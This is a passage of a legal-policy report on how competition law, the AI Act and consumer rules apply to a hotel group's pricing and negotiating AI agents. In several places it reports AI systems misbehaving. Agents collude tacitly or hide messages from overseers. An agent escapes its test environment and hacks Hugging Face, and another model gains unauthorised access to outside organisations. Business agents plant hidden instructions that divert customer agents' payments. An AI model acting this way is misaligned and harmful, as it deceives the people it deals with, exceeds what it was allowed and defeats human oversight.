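The authority must then show a restriction by object or by effect. An exchange restricts competition by object if the information is sensitive and can remove uncertainty about when, how far and in what way competitors will change their conduct. The information need not concern consumer prices; in *T-Mobile* it concerned dealers' commissions. The Commission's examples include current prices, pricing intentions, future capacity and forecasts of demand, so next week's occupancy would be risky for hotels to share. Firms can argue that the exchange helped competition, but they need evidence of benefits that are specific to the exchange and large enough to raise a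 reasonable doubt about its harm to competition.

If it is not clear enough that an information exchange has the object of restricting competition, the authority compares the market with what it would have been without the exchange. The result depends mostly on how much of the market the participants cover and how concentrated it is. Three hotels in a small Danish town could easily restrict competition by sharing data that would do little harm if 300 hotels in Paris shared it.

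Finally, a firm can invoke the exemption in Article 101(3) if it proves that the arrangement produces efficiency gains, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. If the hotels exchanged each hotel's occupancy figures to plan their staffing, they would probably fail on necessity, because a town-wide average would serve nearly as well.

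### *Eturas*: a discount cap in a booking system

The leading EU case on competitors who use the same software came from Lithuania, where travel agencies licensed a booking system called E-TURAS to sell package tours on their own websites. According to the judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the director of Eturas, the company behind the system, emailed at least one agency in August 2009 under the heading "Vote", asking about cutting the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator told at least two agencies through its internal mail that discounts would be capped at 3% from 2 p.m. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

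The Lithuanian Competition Council found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in an anticompetitive practice. It fined all of them except the agency that had reported the scheme. Some agencies replied that they had never read the message, and others had sold nothing through the system. The Lithuanian Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether it could presume that the agencies knew of the cap and had accepted it.

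In its 2016 judgment the CJEU treated knowledge and participation separately. Because of the presumption of innocence, a court could not infer from the mere sending of the message that an agency should have known its content. The court could presume knowledge from the message together with other "objective and consistent indicia", but the agency had to have a realistic chance to rebut this, for instance by proving that it never received the message or did not look at that part of the system until later.

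Once an agency knew, the court could presume that it had tacitly agreed and taken part. The agency could rebut that presumption in three main ways:

- It reported the practice to the authorities.
- It publicly distanced itself. Since it could not know who else had received the message, a clear objection to the administrator could be enough.
- It produced other evidence, such as proof that it had systematically given discounts above 3%.

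The technical cap did not by itself prove that an agency had participated if the authority could not show that the agency knew of the message. *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* (Wiggers, 2026) describes the message and the cap as sufficient for the presumption, omitting the requirement of knowledge. That requirement decided the case when it returned to Lithuania, where the court held liable only the agencies that had known of the message and had not objected (Lawrance and Linsner, 2017, *Eturas*). Some agencies had admitted knowing, so the outcome gives little guidance on how much circumstantial evidence an authority needs when none admits it.

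An AI agent that handles a hotel group's mail could weaken the best defence in *Eturas*, where a travel agency could plausibly say that nobody had opened the notice. The agent opens everything within seconds, and its log records when. The court in *Eturas* did not have to decide whether a firm knows what only its agent has read, but a firm whose agent acted on a message would struggle to deny receiving it. However, the agent can also object immediately and keep a copy. The group should configure it to refuse such information, keep the message away from the pricing system and alert a lawyer.

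### Shared tools, averages and one-way disclosure

The Commission's guidelines treat an agreement among competitors to use a common pricing algorithm as "collusion by code", which is typically a cartel and a restriction by object. Without such an agreement, legality depends mainly on what data the tool uses. Firms may lawfully feed public data into pricing software. But if an IT company pools competitors' sensitive data in a pricing tool they all use, this could amount to collusion among them.

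One-way disclosure can be enough for a concerted practice because it removes the recipient's uncertainty. Once hotel A in Lyon emails hotel B its rates for next month, B no longer has to guess whether A will stay at €140, even if B never replies. B risks liability if it asked for or accepted the information, and under *Anic* it is presumed to have used what it learned.

Entering a rule in a shared pricing tool can also count as disclosure. The Commission gives the example of a rule that sets a price 5% above the lowest on a platform, which it considers likely to infringe Article 101 even without an explicit agreement. Such rules can raise prices quickly. If two hotels each price 5% above the other, a €100 room costs about €265 after each has repriced ten times. However, the Commission does not explain whether the tool's other users must be able to see the rule. If they cannot, it is unclear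 what the firm that entered it has disclosed to them.

The guidelines are also unclear about when a recipient is liable for information that arrives through a third party such as a vendor. Under the main text, the recipient must have known of the anticompetitive aims and intended to contribute to them, but under the summary table at the end of the chapter, it is enough that the recipient requested or accepted the information and acted on it. A careful hotel should assume that an authority will rely on the table.

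Van Bael & Bellis' *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) concludes from the awareness test that a buyer may best reduce its legal risk by knowing less about a vendor's product and its other customers. The law firm adds that these details are usually selling points, so few buyers will stay ignorant of them. Staying ignorant is also risky after *VM Remonts*, under which a client is liable for risks that it could reasonably have foreseen and accepted.

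Sharing averages is safer than sharing individual figures, especially when the averages cover many firms. If a tool tells a hotel charging €110 that it and its only rival charge €120 on average, the hotel can work out that the rival charges €130. An average across 50 hotels reveals almost nothing about any one of them. The Commission therefore considers sharing aggregated data unlikely to restrict competition unless the data comes from a few firms with a large share of the market.

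The age of the information also matters, although the guidelines give tests that conflict for hotels. Information may count as historical once it is several times older than the usual pricing cycle, which could mean a few weeks for a hotel that reprices daily. But the Commission also considers the age of the data firms normally rely on, and hotels pricing rooms for a trade fair rely on last year's data.

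The guidelines, like US law, let a corporate buyer mention a rival hotel's unpublished rate to get a better deal, unless the buyer knows of an arrangement between the hotels and passes on the rate to help carry it out.

### Prices as signals

Competitors can also make contact through public announcements. The Commission distinguishes between prices that customers can use and statements that mainly inform rivals. A petrol station that displays its current price helps drivers compare, even though the station across the road can read the sign. A firm that announces a price it may never charge helps customers much less, and can use the announcement to test whether competitors will follow.

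In 2016 the Commission closed a case about container shipping on this basis. Shipping lines had regularly announced intended price increases on their websites, weeks before they were due to take effect, and customers could not rely on the figures. The companies settled by committing to announce prices no more than 31 days ahead and to treat them as binding maximums.

The Commission's guidelines also give the example of a chief executive who tells investors that the industry needs a price rise and that she would follow any increase her competitors announced. If the competitors respond through their own statements or prices, the authority may treat the exchange as a concerted practice. Public statements can also justify an inspection. According to Steptoe's *Dawn Raids by the European Commission*, the EU's General Court accepted in July 2025 that Michelin's public remarks about future prices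 supported a suspicion of coordination on replacement tyres, but it rejected their use as evidence about an earlier period.

The second *Wood Pulp* judgment, in 1993, limits this theory. Pulp producers had announced prices to their customers each quarter, at similar times and similar levels. The CJEU held that the announcements did not themselves infringe the treaty, and that parallel conduct proves concertation only if there is no other plausible explanation. Parallel prices in a transparent market with few sellers usually have another plausible explanation.

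### Enforcement so far

In the older cases, people made the plan and used software to help carry it out. In 2016, when EU law still applied in Britain, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two poster sellers on Amazon had agreed not to undercut each other and had programmed repricing software to carry out the agreement. It fined one of them, Trod, £163,371 and gave immunity to the other, which had reported the cartel.

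In July 2018 the Commission fined Asus, Denon & Marantz, Philips and Pioneer a total of €111 million for resale price maintenance, in which a supplier dictates its retailers' prices. The case involved no cartel among the manufacturers. Wiggers recounts that they used monitoring software to find retailers that discounted, then threatened or punished those retailers. Many large online retailers matched competitors' prices automatically, so forcing one shop to raise its price could raise prices at others. A hotel group that used an AI agent to find travel agencies selling its rooms too cheaply, then cut off their supply, could face a similar case.

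Authorities have since turned to software that may itself coordinate prices. Freshfields' *EU Steps Up on Algorithmic Pricing Cartels* reports that Linsey McCallum, a senior Commission competition official, confirmed that several investigations were under way, a statement Wiggers dates to July 2025. In March 2026, McCallum said the Commission was reviewing pricing algorithms on a large scale for anomalies. Paul, Weiss' *Enforcement on Algorithmic Pricing Starts to Bite in Europe* (2026) reports that, as of that month, the Commission had not made any of the investigations public and was preparing a study of modern pricing and the risk of collusion.

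Wiggers lists several national inquiries that show what officials are looking for:

| Country | Subject | What the authority is examining |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Banks | Whether pricing algorithms fed from a large credit database aligned loan rates and fees |
| Poland | Three drug wholesalers with about 80% of the market | Whether shared IT systems carried prices, margins and pharmacy sales |
| Netherlands | Airlines | How algorithms set fares; a market study with no suspected infringement |
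| United Kingdom | Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data firm STR | Whether the hotels exchanged sensitive data through an analytics service |

The UK is outside the EU, but its ban on anticompetitive agreements closely follows Article 101. The case is about hotels, and it matters to any group that buys benchmarking reports, even if no software sets its prices.

The most detailed recent action came from Denmark. In May 2025 Dinero, an accounting-software company owned by Visma, advertised an AI assistant that compared each customer's accounts with anonymous data from 99,000 other businesses. On LinkedIn, its chief executive gave an example of the advice: a carpenter in Copenhagen who charged 10% less than average should consider raising prices. The assistant also compared margins, marketing costs and rent. According to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Visma Dinero’s AI Assistant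 Had Potential to Harm Competition in Multiple Markets* (2026), officials raided Dinero in June, and the company switched off the features during the raid. Only selected test users had tried them.

In December 2025 the authority told Dinero its provisional view that the company and its test users had taken part in agreements or concerted practices to share and raise hourly prices. In May 2026 it closed the case with a warning and did not decide whether anyone had broken the law, partly because Dinero had reacted quickly. It published its legal reasoning in Danish, as Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen's *Indskærpelse vedrørende mulig informationsudveksling mellem konkurrenter via Dineros AI-baserede Assistent* (2026).

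The Danish warning covers more than the Commission's guidelines. The authority considers price recommendations unlawful as a rule, whether or not users follow them, and even if the figures are misleading. It sees a risk even in averages of public prices, especially if the tool suggests an increase and each user knows that competitors are getting the same advice. Yet carpentry in Copenhagen is a fragmented trade, where the Commission would normally expect aggregated data to do little harm. The advice to raise prices probably explains the difference, because it turns a statistic into a target. No court has tested the authority's reasoning in this case, but the group's Danish hotels should avoid any vendor product that tells them they are "below market" and should charge more.

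### High prices under Article 102

Article 102 does not require contact between competitors, so it could cover an agent that learns to charge too much, but only if the firm using it is dominant. The CJEU presumes dominance at a market share of 50%, and findings of dominance below 40% are rare. The hotel group might be dominant in a remote resort, but is unlikely to be in Lyon or Copenhagen.

A dominant firm abuses its position if its price bears no reasonable relation to the economic value of the product. Under the two-part test in *United Brands* (1978), the authority first asks whether the gap between cost and price is excessive, then whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products. The Commission lost the excessive-pricing part of that case because it had not analysed the company's costs properly.

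Comparing prices with costs is especially hard for hotels, because most of the cost of a room is the building and the staff, which the hotel pays for whether or not the room is occupied. A rate of €400 during a trade fair looks excessive next to €50 for cleaning and breakfast, but it may also have to cover the cost of rooms that are empty in January. An authority would have to decide how to spread the fixed costs over the year before it could call any night's price excessive.

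Authorities have had more success with medicines that have no substitute. In 2018 the Danish authority found that the distributor CD Pharma had abused its dominance by raising the price of a drug used in childbirth from 45 to 945 kroner. A price only as far above the competitive level as those found in most pricing experiments would be much harder to condemn. The European Commission's forthcoming guidelines on Article 102 will not help much, because they cover only exclusionary abuses, according to its *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026).

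Article 102 also forbids a dominant firm from charging trading partners different prices for equivalent transactions if this puts some at a competitive disadvantage. That could apply if a dominant firm's agent charged two competing tour operators different rates for the same rooms. But since *MEO* (2018), an authority must show that the difference tends to distort competition between the operators, and it is not enough that one paid more. The rule is hard to apply to hotel guests because they do not compete with one another.

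Two or more firms can also hold a dominant position collectively. Under the *Airtours* judgment (2002), a merger case whose test the EU courts have since applied to Article 102, the authority must show three things:

- Each firm can quickly see whether the others are keeping to the common policy.
- The firms have a lasting reason to keep to it, usually because the others would retaliate.
- Competitors and customers cannot undermine it.

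Pricing agents make the first condition easy to meet, since they can read rivals' rates on booking sites within minutes. The second is harder to meet, because most untrained agents in the experiments described earlier did not punish price cuts. A market where prices stay high from habit or error would fail the test even though guests overpay. The third condition depends on new hotels, holiday flats and travellers who can stay elsewhere. Meeting all three proves only dominance, so the authority would still have to find an abuse and would face the difficulties of *United Brands* again.

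Authorities have had more success against platforms that control other firms' prices. According to Freshfields, Germany's competition authority criticised Amazon in June 2025 for mechanisms that influence third-party sellers' prices. By March 2026 Germany had prohibited a major online platform from using such controls, treating them as an abuse of dominance, according to Paul, Weiss. In May, *Amazon's pricing practices facing EU scrutiny over gatekeeper-law compliance* (Crofts, 2026) reported that the Commission had also asked Amazon for information about its price management under the DMA, without opening a formal investigation. These cases help sellers on a platform, but not guests who overpay because several independent hotels all charge too much.

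### Agents that collude on their own

Two agents that keep prices high without contact can therefore fall outside both articles. In September 2025, Emanuele Tarantino, the Commission's chief competition economist, said the risk of agents colluding on their own initiative requires "serious reflections" from enforcers (Comte, Crofts and Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*). The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) raises the same possibility for advanced systems told to maximise profit. According to Paul, Weiss, the CMA also thinks agents might hide messages to each other in harmless-looking text.

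The economist Catherine Tucker takes a calmer view in *How does competition policy need to change in a world of AI*. She treats AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, and argues that lower costs usually encourage competition. She concludes that the traditional tools of competition policy are robust, though she is less sure that policy-makers will have an easy time. She discloses that she has consulted for many technology companies.

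Tucker's argument is strongest for agents that share data, exchange messages or work for a common vendor, because Article 101 already covers these. It is weaker for agents that only watch one another. Forecasting demand better may lower prices, but forecasting a rival's reaction better can raise them. The experiments show that the second effect is possible, but nobody yet knows how large it is in real hotel markets. Extending the idea of contact to every algorithm that reacts to a competitor would be a poor response, because it would also condemn ordinary price-matching, which often benefits customers.

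Some authorities can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies without proving an infringement. The UK's CMA has this power, Germany gave its authority a similar one in 2023 and Denmark followed in 2024, but the Commission has no general power of this kind. In Denmark, officials could in principle require hotels to change how their agents react to rivals even if nobody had broken Article 101.

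### An agent that uses only public data

The hotel group should usually be safe under Article 101 too if its own agent only reads posted rates. The Commission accepts that firms may use algorithms independently to monitor competitors and set their own prices. If rates in Lyon rise together, the group can rely on the second *Wood Pulp* judgment to offer another plausible explanation, that each hotel is reacting to public prices. Van Bael & Bellis thinks this use of algorithms should in principle remain lawful even if it becomes widespread and margins rise.

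The group must still make sure that its data is public. The Commission does not count information as public if the cost of collecting it deters customers and other firms. A paid feed of rates that any guest could look up should count as public here too. Corporate discounts that somebody gathered by asking travel buyers probably would not, since information is not readily accessible to competitors just because it can be collected from customers.

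An agent that punishes price cuts is harder to judge. If the neighbour drops to €100 and the agent follows, guests can book the lower rate, so this looks like adaptation and should be lawful. But if the agent posts €60 for two minutes at four in the morning, when the neighbour's software is checking prices but almost no guests are, and then returns to €140, the €60 price serves mainly as a threat. The Commission treats a public disclosure as a restriction by object if it shows competitors how the firm will react to their conduct and does not clearly benefit customers.

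Agents could also learn to use prices as a code. If either of two hotels' agents set rates ending in 07 before raising prices, and the other then followed, the exchange would be contact even though every rate was public. Van Bael & Bellis notes that the guidelines give little help in distinguishing such communication from lawful parallel behaviour. A firm whose employees knew nothing of the code would argue that it had never concerted with anyone. The Commission would probably answer that the algorithm remains under the firm's control and that conduct which is illegal offline is very likely illegal online.

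The limits suggested for the US hotels would remove most of this uncertainty, because the agent would post only bookable rates and seldom withdraw them. The group could also have the agent use whole-euro rates and keep each price up for at least an hour. A price posted for two minutes at four in the morning is also easier to explain if the agent's logs show that a faulty data feed caused it.

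## AI Act duties and consumer rules for agents that negotiate

The hotel group's agent also bargains with people, such as a guest who wants a cheaper room or a travel manager booking for 200 staff. In the EU, the AI Act, consumer law and data-protection law govern how the agent treats them. The US has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so the FTC and the states do most of the regulating.

### Provider or deployer

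The group's duties under the AI Act depend on whether it built the agent or bought it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a company that develops an agent and uses it in the EU under its own name as both provider and deployer. If the group buys the agent, the vendor is the provider. The group also becomes a provider if it modifies the agent, for instance by training it on new data, and uses it under its own name. The provider has the most important duty for a negotiating agent, which is to tell people that it is an AI.

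### Step one: banned practices

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists the nine practices that Article 5 bans. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, sets out the conditions for the ban on manipulation. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

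Suppose the agent falsely tells a guest that only one room is left, and she pays €160 instead of finding one elsewhere for €140. The agent has deceived her and changed her decision, but a €20 loss is unlikely to be significant harm. The case for significant harm is much stronger if the same lie persuades a pensioner to prepay €9,000 for a non-refundable stay. Article 5 also bans exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

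The ban on social scoring could also apply. For example, a vendor might rate travellers on several years of social-media behaviour, and the agent might then refuse discounts to those with low scores. The Act forbids such unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

### Step two: high-risk uses

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if Annex III of the Act lists its use. The annex covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary retail pricing, so an agent that only sets or negotiates room rates is not high-risk.

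Adding features could still bring the group's agent under Annex III. If the agent decides which couples may pay for a wedding in instalments, it is probably assessing creditworthiness. If it prices travel insurance with medical cover, the group would have to ask whether that counts as health insurance. A voice agent that infers from a caller's tone how badly he wants the room might also be covered, because Annex III includes emotion recognition based on biometric data. Inferring this from the words of an email would not count, because text is not biometric data.

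Some listed systems are not classed as high-risk because they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, and a provider that relies on it must document its reasons.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only if they fall within the areas already listed and are at least as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights as the existing uses. Hotel rates would be hard to fit under "essential private services", so high prices alone are unlikely to make the group's agent high-risk.

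### Step three: telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Under Article 50, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's guidelines expressly apply this duty to agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things. People must learn this no later than the first exchange, even when the agent writes first. The duty also covers people acting for a company, such as the travel manager in Copenhagen.

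The guidelines add that an agent must disclose whom it is acting for. Article 50 does not mention this requirement, and the guidelines do not bind the courts, so a provider could contest it. A hotel has little reason to object, since it wants the buyer to know whose rooms are on offer.

The Article 50 duty does not apply if a sales manager properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it herself. Merely having the power to intervene is not enough. Calls between two agents also fall outside Article 50 if no person is meant to see the output. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will deal with a person, it should make the agent identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

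Under the guidelines, a buyer's agent should also disclose its role. At key steps, such as authorising a purchase, it should tell the person it works for that it is an AI, including when it has relied on another AI system's output. For example, a travel manager about to approve a rate should know that an AI is asking for the approval. She does not have to be told which model the hotel used or the lowest rate its agent could accept.

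Article 50 has two further duties that may affect the group. Providers of systems that generate text must mark it in a machine-readable way as far as technically feasible, and marking a three-line email is difficult. Deployers of emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, so if the group's voice agent used it, the group would have to tell callers even if a vendor had supplied the agent.

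### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules but kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for the transparency duties. The dates below come mainly from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

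| Applies from | Duty | Effect on the hotel group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans in Article 5; measures to improve staff's understanding of AI | Binds the group now |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models | Binds the company that supplies the model |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement by the Commission and national authorities | Binds the group if it is the provider or uses emotion recognition |
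| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August; a new ban on AI-made intimate images without consent | Only the marking duty is likely to matter |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III | Matters only if the agent assesses credit, prices life or health insurance, or recognises emotions |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | None |

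The Omnibus also softened the duty on staff training. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any specific level of understanding.

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the changes as more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time. The delay makes little difference for an agent that sells rooms.

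### Model providers and the Commission's first cases

The company that supplies the underlying model must separately document it, publish a summary of its training content, and give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A hotel group that builds its agent on a supplier's model can use the information duty to ask about the model's limits, and can complain to the AI Office if the supplier breaks the rules.

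Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model through its programming interface and request its source code. It can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and it can fine providers that infringe the Act. Anyone, including a guest or a rival hotel, can complain to the national authorities about a system built on one of these models.

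The first test of the Commission's powers concerns security incidents rather than pricing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

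Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still at that stage. The Commission's best answer is probably Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. But Article 55 binds only providers of models the Act covers, so much may depend on whether these models, or close versions of them, were already on the market.

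The exemption also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. The agent's attacks on real companies do not seem to fit that definition, because nobody intended them.

The same distinction applies to the hotel group's own tests. Running the agent in a simulated market before release is exempt, but a one-week pilot with real guests in Copenhagen is not, so the agent would have to tell those guests that it is an AI.

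### Why an agent can comply with the Act and run a cartel

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and none of its three steps involves checking whether a price is competitive. Suppose two hotels' agents exchange next month's rates and agree to charge €140. Each agent tells guests that it is an AI, manipulates no one and is not used for insurance or credit. Both hotels can comply fully with the AI Act and still infringe Article 101 TFEU.

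The Act also requires least of the exchange between the two agents, because there is no person in it to inform. The detailed logging rules cover only high-risk systems, so the Act does not oblige either hotel to keep a record of the messages. Model providers are unlikely to look for price-fixing either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, but a cartel between two hotels is far from what the drafters had in mind.

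The AI Act connects to competition law in Article 74, which requires national authorities that supervise AI systems to report relevant information to the Commission and to national competition authorities. An official investigating an agent for posing as a human could therefore pass on what its messages revealed about rates.

### Personalised prices in the EU

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required a trader to tell consumers, before they buy online, if it used automated decision-making to personalise the price. The notice need not state how much the price changed or why. The duty does not cover prices that simply follow demand, according to the recitals of the directive that introduced it. The group therefore owes no notice if the agent raises every guest's rate from €140 to €152 because rooms are filling up, but it must tell a guest that her price is personalised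 if the agent quotes her €152 because it infers from her browsing history that she will pay it.

Individual bargaining is harder to classify. An agent that moves from €150 to €135 after a guest makes two counteroffers has set a price for her by automated means, but it may have used only her offers. The recital addresses profiling that lets a trader assess someone's purchasing power. A court could find that an agent does this when it infers from a guest's messages that her trip is urgent. The group would be wise to give the notice whenever its agent negotiates with a consumer, since the notice is only one sentence long.

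The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers, whether or not they cause significant harm. It would cover the false claim about the last room. It could also cover a bluff such as "€130 is the lowest I can go" when the group has authorised €110, because a trader may not mislead consumers about a price advantage. Human salespeople often make such statements, but a group whose agent makes them will have the agent's instructions and messages on file.

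Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU applied it to a credit score that lenders relied on heavily. European data-protection authorities have accepted that personalised prices could qualify if they are so high that they effectively bar someone from a product, but a small difference, such as paying €12 more than another guest for a hotel room, would not. A qualifying decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, though the firm must then let them reach a human and contest the result.

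None of these consumer rules helps the travel manager much, because she acts for a company and so is not a consumer. Her employer pays, and it has no rights under the GDPR. It still has competition law, the AI Act's notice, contract law and whatever protection national law gives businesses.

The Commission has been planning a Digital Fairness Act to update these rules. Its 2025 consultation covered manipulative interface design and unfair personalisation, including of prices. In its work programme, it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year.

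### US rules on bargaining with individuals

Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, so the lie about the last room would be deceptive in Nevada, as it would be in France. Since May 2025 an FTC rule has also required hotels to show the total price, including mandatory fees. If the agent offers a room at $150 and adds a $30 resort fee at checkout, the group has broken the rule.

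No general federal law requires a firm to disclose that a price is personalised. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that pricing companies could use data as detailed as a shopper's location and mouse movements, but their study created no legal duties.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires a business that sets a price by algorithm using a consumer's personal data to display the words "this price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation challenged it as compelled speech, but a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the suit in October 2025, and the duty took effect the next month. RealPage's challenge to New York's law on rent software has gone better so far, which suggests that a state can more easily require a factual notice than ban a price recommendation.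 The hotel group has no hotels in New York, but the disclosure law covers firms that do business there, and many guests at the group's New Jersey hotels book from New York.

Rules on disclosing that an agent is an AI vary by state. California forbids using a bot to deceive someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Maine requires a notice if a chatbot could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human. Utah generally requires disclosure only when the consumer asks. Colorado's broader 2024 law covers discrimination in decisions in areas such as lending, housing and insurance, so it resembles the EU's high-risk rules and would not cover room rates. The legislature postponed it in 2025.

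The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on them in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatening states with the loss of some federal funding. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, so a firm that stopped complying because of it would take a considerable risk. New York's price notice also looks hard to challenge, because it regulates what a shop tells its customers, not how AI models are designed.

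| What the group's agent does | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Raises every rate as rooms fill up | No notice | No notice |
| Charges one guest more because of her data | The group must state that the price is personalised | Prescribed notice in New York; no general federal duty |
| Bargains by email with a guest | The agent must identify itself as an AI | Depends on the state; misleading the guest can be deceptive |
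| Lies about the last room | Unfair practice; also banned by the AI Act if significant harm is likely | Deceptive under section 5 |
| Bargains by email with a travel manager | The agent must identify itself as an AI | Mostly contract law |

### What happens when agents bargain

In Project Deal, an experiment in which Anthropic's staff let AI agents trade their belongings, people represented by the weaker model lost about a fifth of the median price per item and did not notice. The same percentage would not apply to hotel rooms, because public rates limit how far a price can move.

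Larger simulations show that a consumer's agent can do badly in ways other than negotiating a poor price. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built an artificial market in which 100 customer agents looked for restaurants and home-repair firms among 300 business agents. They measured each customer's welfare as the value of what the agent bought minus the price. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool returned the most suitable businesses, but results fell sharply with realistic search and with more options to consider. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A hotel whose agent answers in one second could therefore win bookings from a cheaper neighbour whose agent takes a minute.

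The Microsoft team also let some business agents cheat by using invented credentials, fake reviews or instructions hidden in their messages. The hidden instructions diverted every payment to the dishonest businesses when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o, but agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them. Newer models may do better than these two, which are now old, but not all customers will have the newest.

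In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had models bargain over consumer goods as buyers and sellers. Different models got significantly different deals for their users, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. The instructions given to an agent also matter. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and staged more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of the gains, so someone with a good model and poor instructions could still get the worse deal.

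### Does the law help the person with the weaker agent?

Neither the EU nor the US has a rule against winning a negotiation because your agent is better. The AI Act requires notice that a consumer is dealing with an AI, but not of how good that AI is compared with her own. EU law on unfair practices and the FTC's power over deception both require something misleading, and an agent can get a better price through honest, patient bargaining.

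The closest US rule is the FTC's ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses can add up to a substantial injury, as when an extra $3 on each of two million bookings totals $6 million. Project Deal supports the claim that consumers cannot reasonably avoid such losses, since people can hardly avoid a loss they do not notice. But a hotel would argue that its guests could have looked up the public rate, and that charging different customers different prices is normal. The FTC would probably lose that case unless the hotel had also hidden something.

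A guest may have a better claim against the company that supplied her own agent. If the company advertised an assistant that "always gets the best rate" and knew that the cheap version regularly did worse, the advertisement was misleading under both US and EU law. The FTC has acted against exaggerated claims about AI, including DoNotPay's claims about its "robot lawyer".

It is unclear whether the AI Act and EU consumer law protect a person whose agent is cheated by a stronger one. Article 5 of the Act protects a person's decisions, and consumer law protects those of an average consumer. If a hotel's agent plants a hidden instruction that makes a guest's agent accept €180, it has manipulated software, and the guest may never have read the message. A court could treat her agent's decision as hers, as contract law tends to do, and find that the hotel distorted it. National laws on fraud and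 computer misuse may also apply. Until a court decides, a guest whose agent handles the whole booking has less certain protection than one who reads the messages herself.

The hotel group can limit the damage without waiting for a rule by forbidding its agent to quote a consumer more than the public rate for the same room and night. A guest with a weak agent would then pay €140 where one with a strong agent might get €126, but she would pay no more than a guest who never bargained.

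## Getting an agent onto other companies' platforms

An agent can only buy, sell or bargain where someone gives it access. The hotel group's agent needs access to Booking to manage the group's listings and to a wholesale marketplace to order towels, and guests' agents need access to the group's own website to book a room. Site owners often object. In the United States they can usually keep agents out, although since August 2026 they have had trouble using anti-hacking law to do it. The EU makes a few large companies open specific parts of their products to rivals' agents and leaves most other companies free to refuse.

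### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

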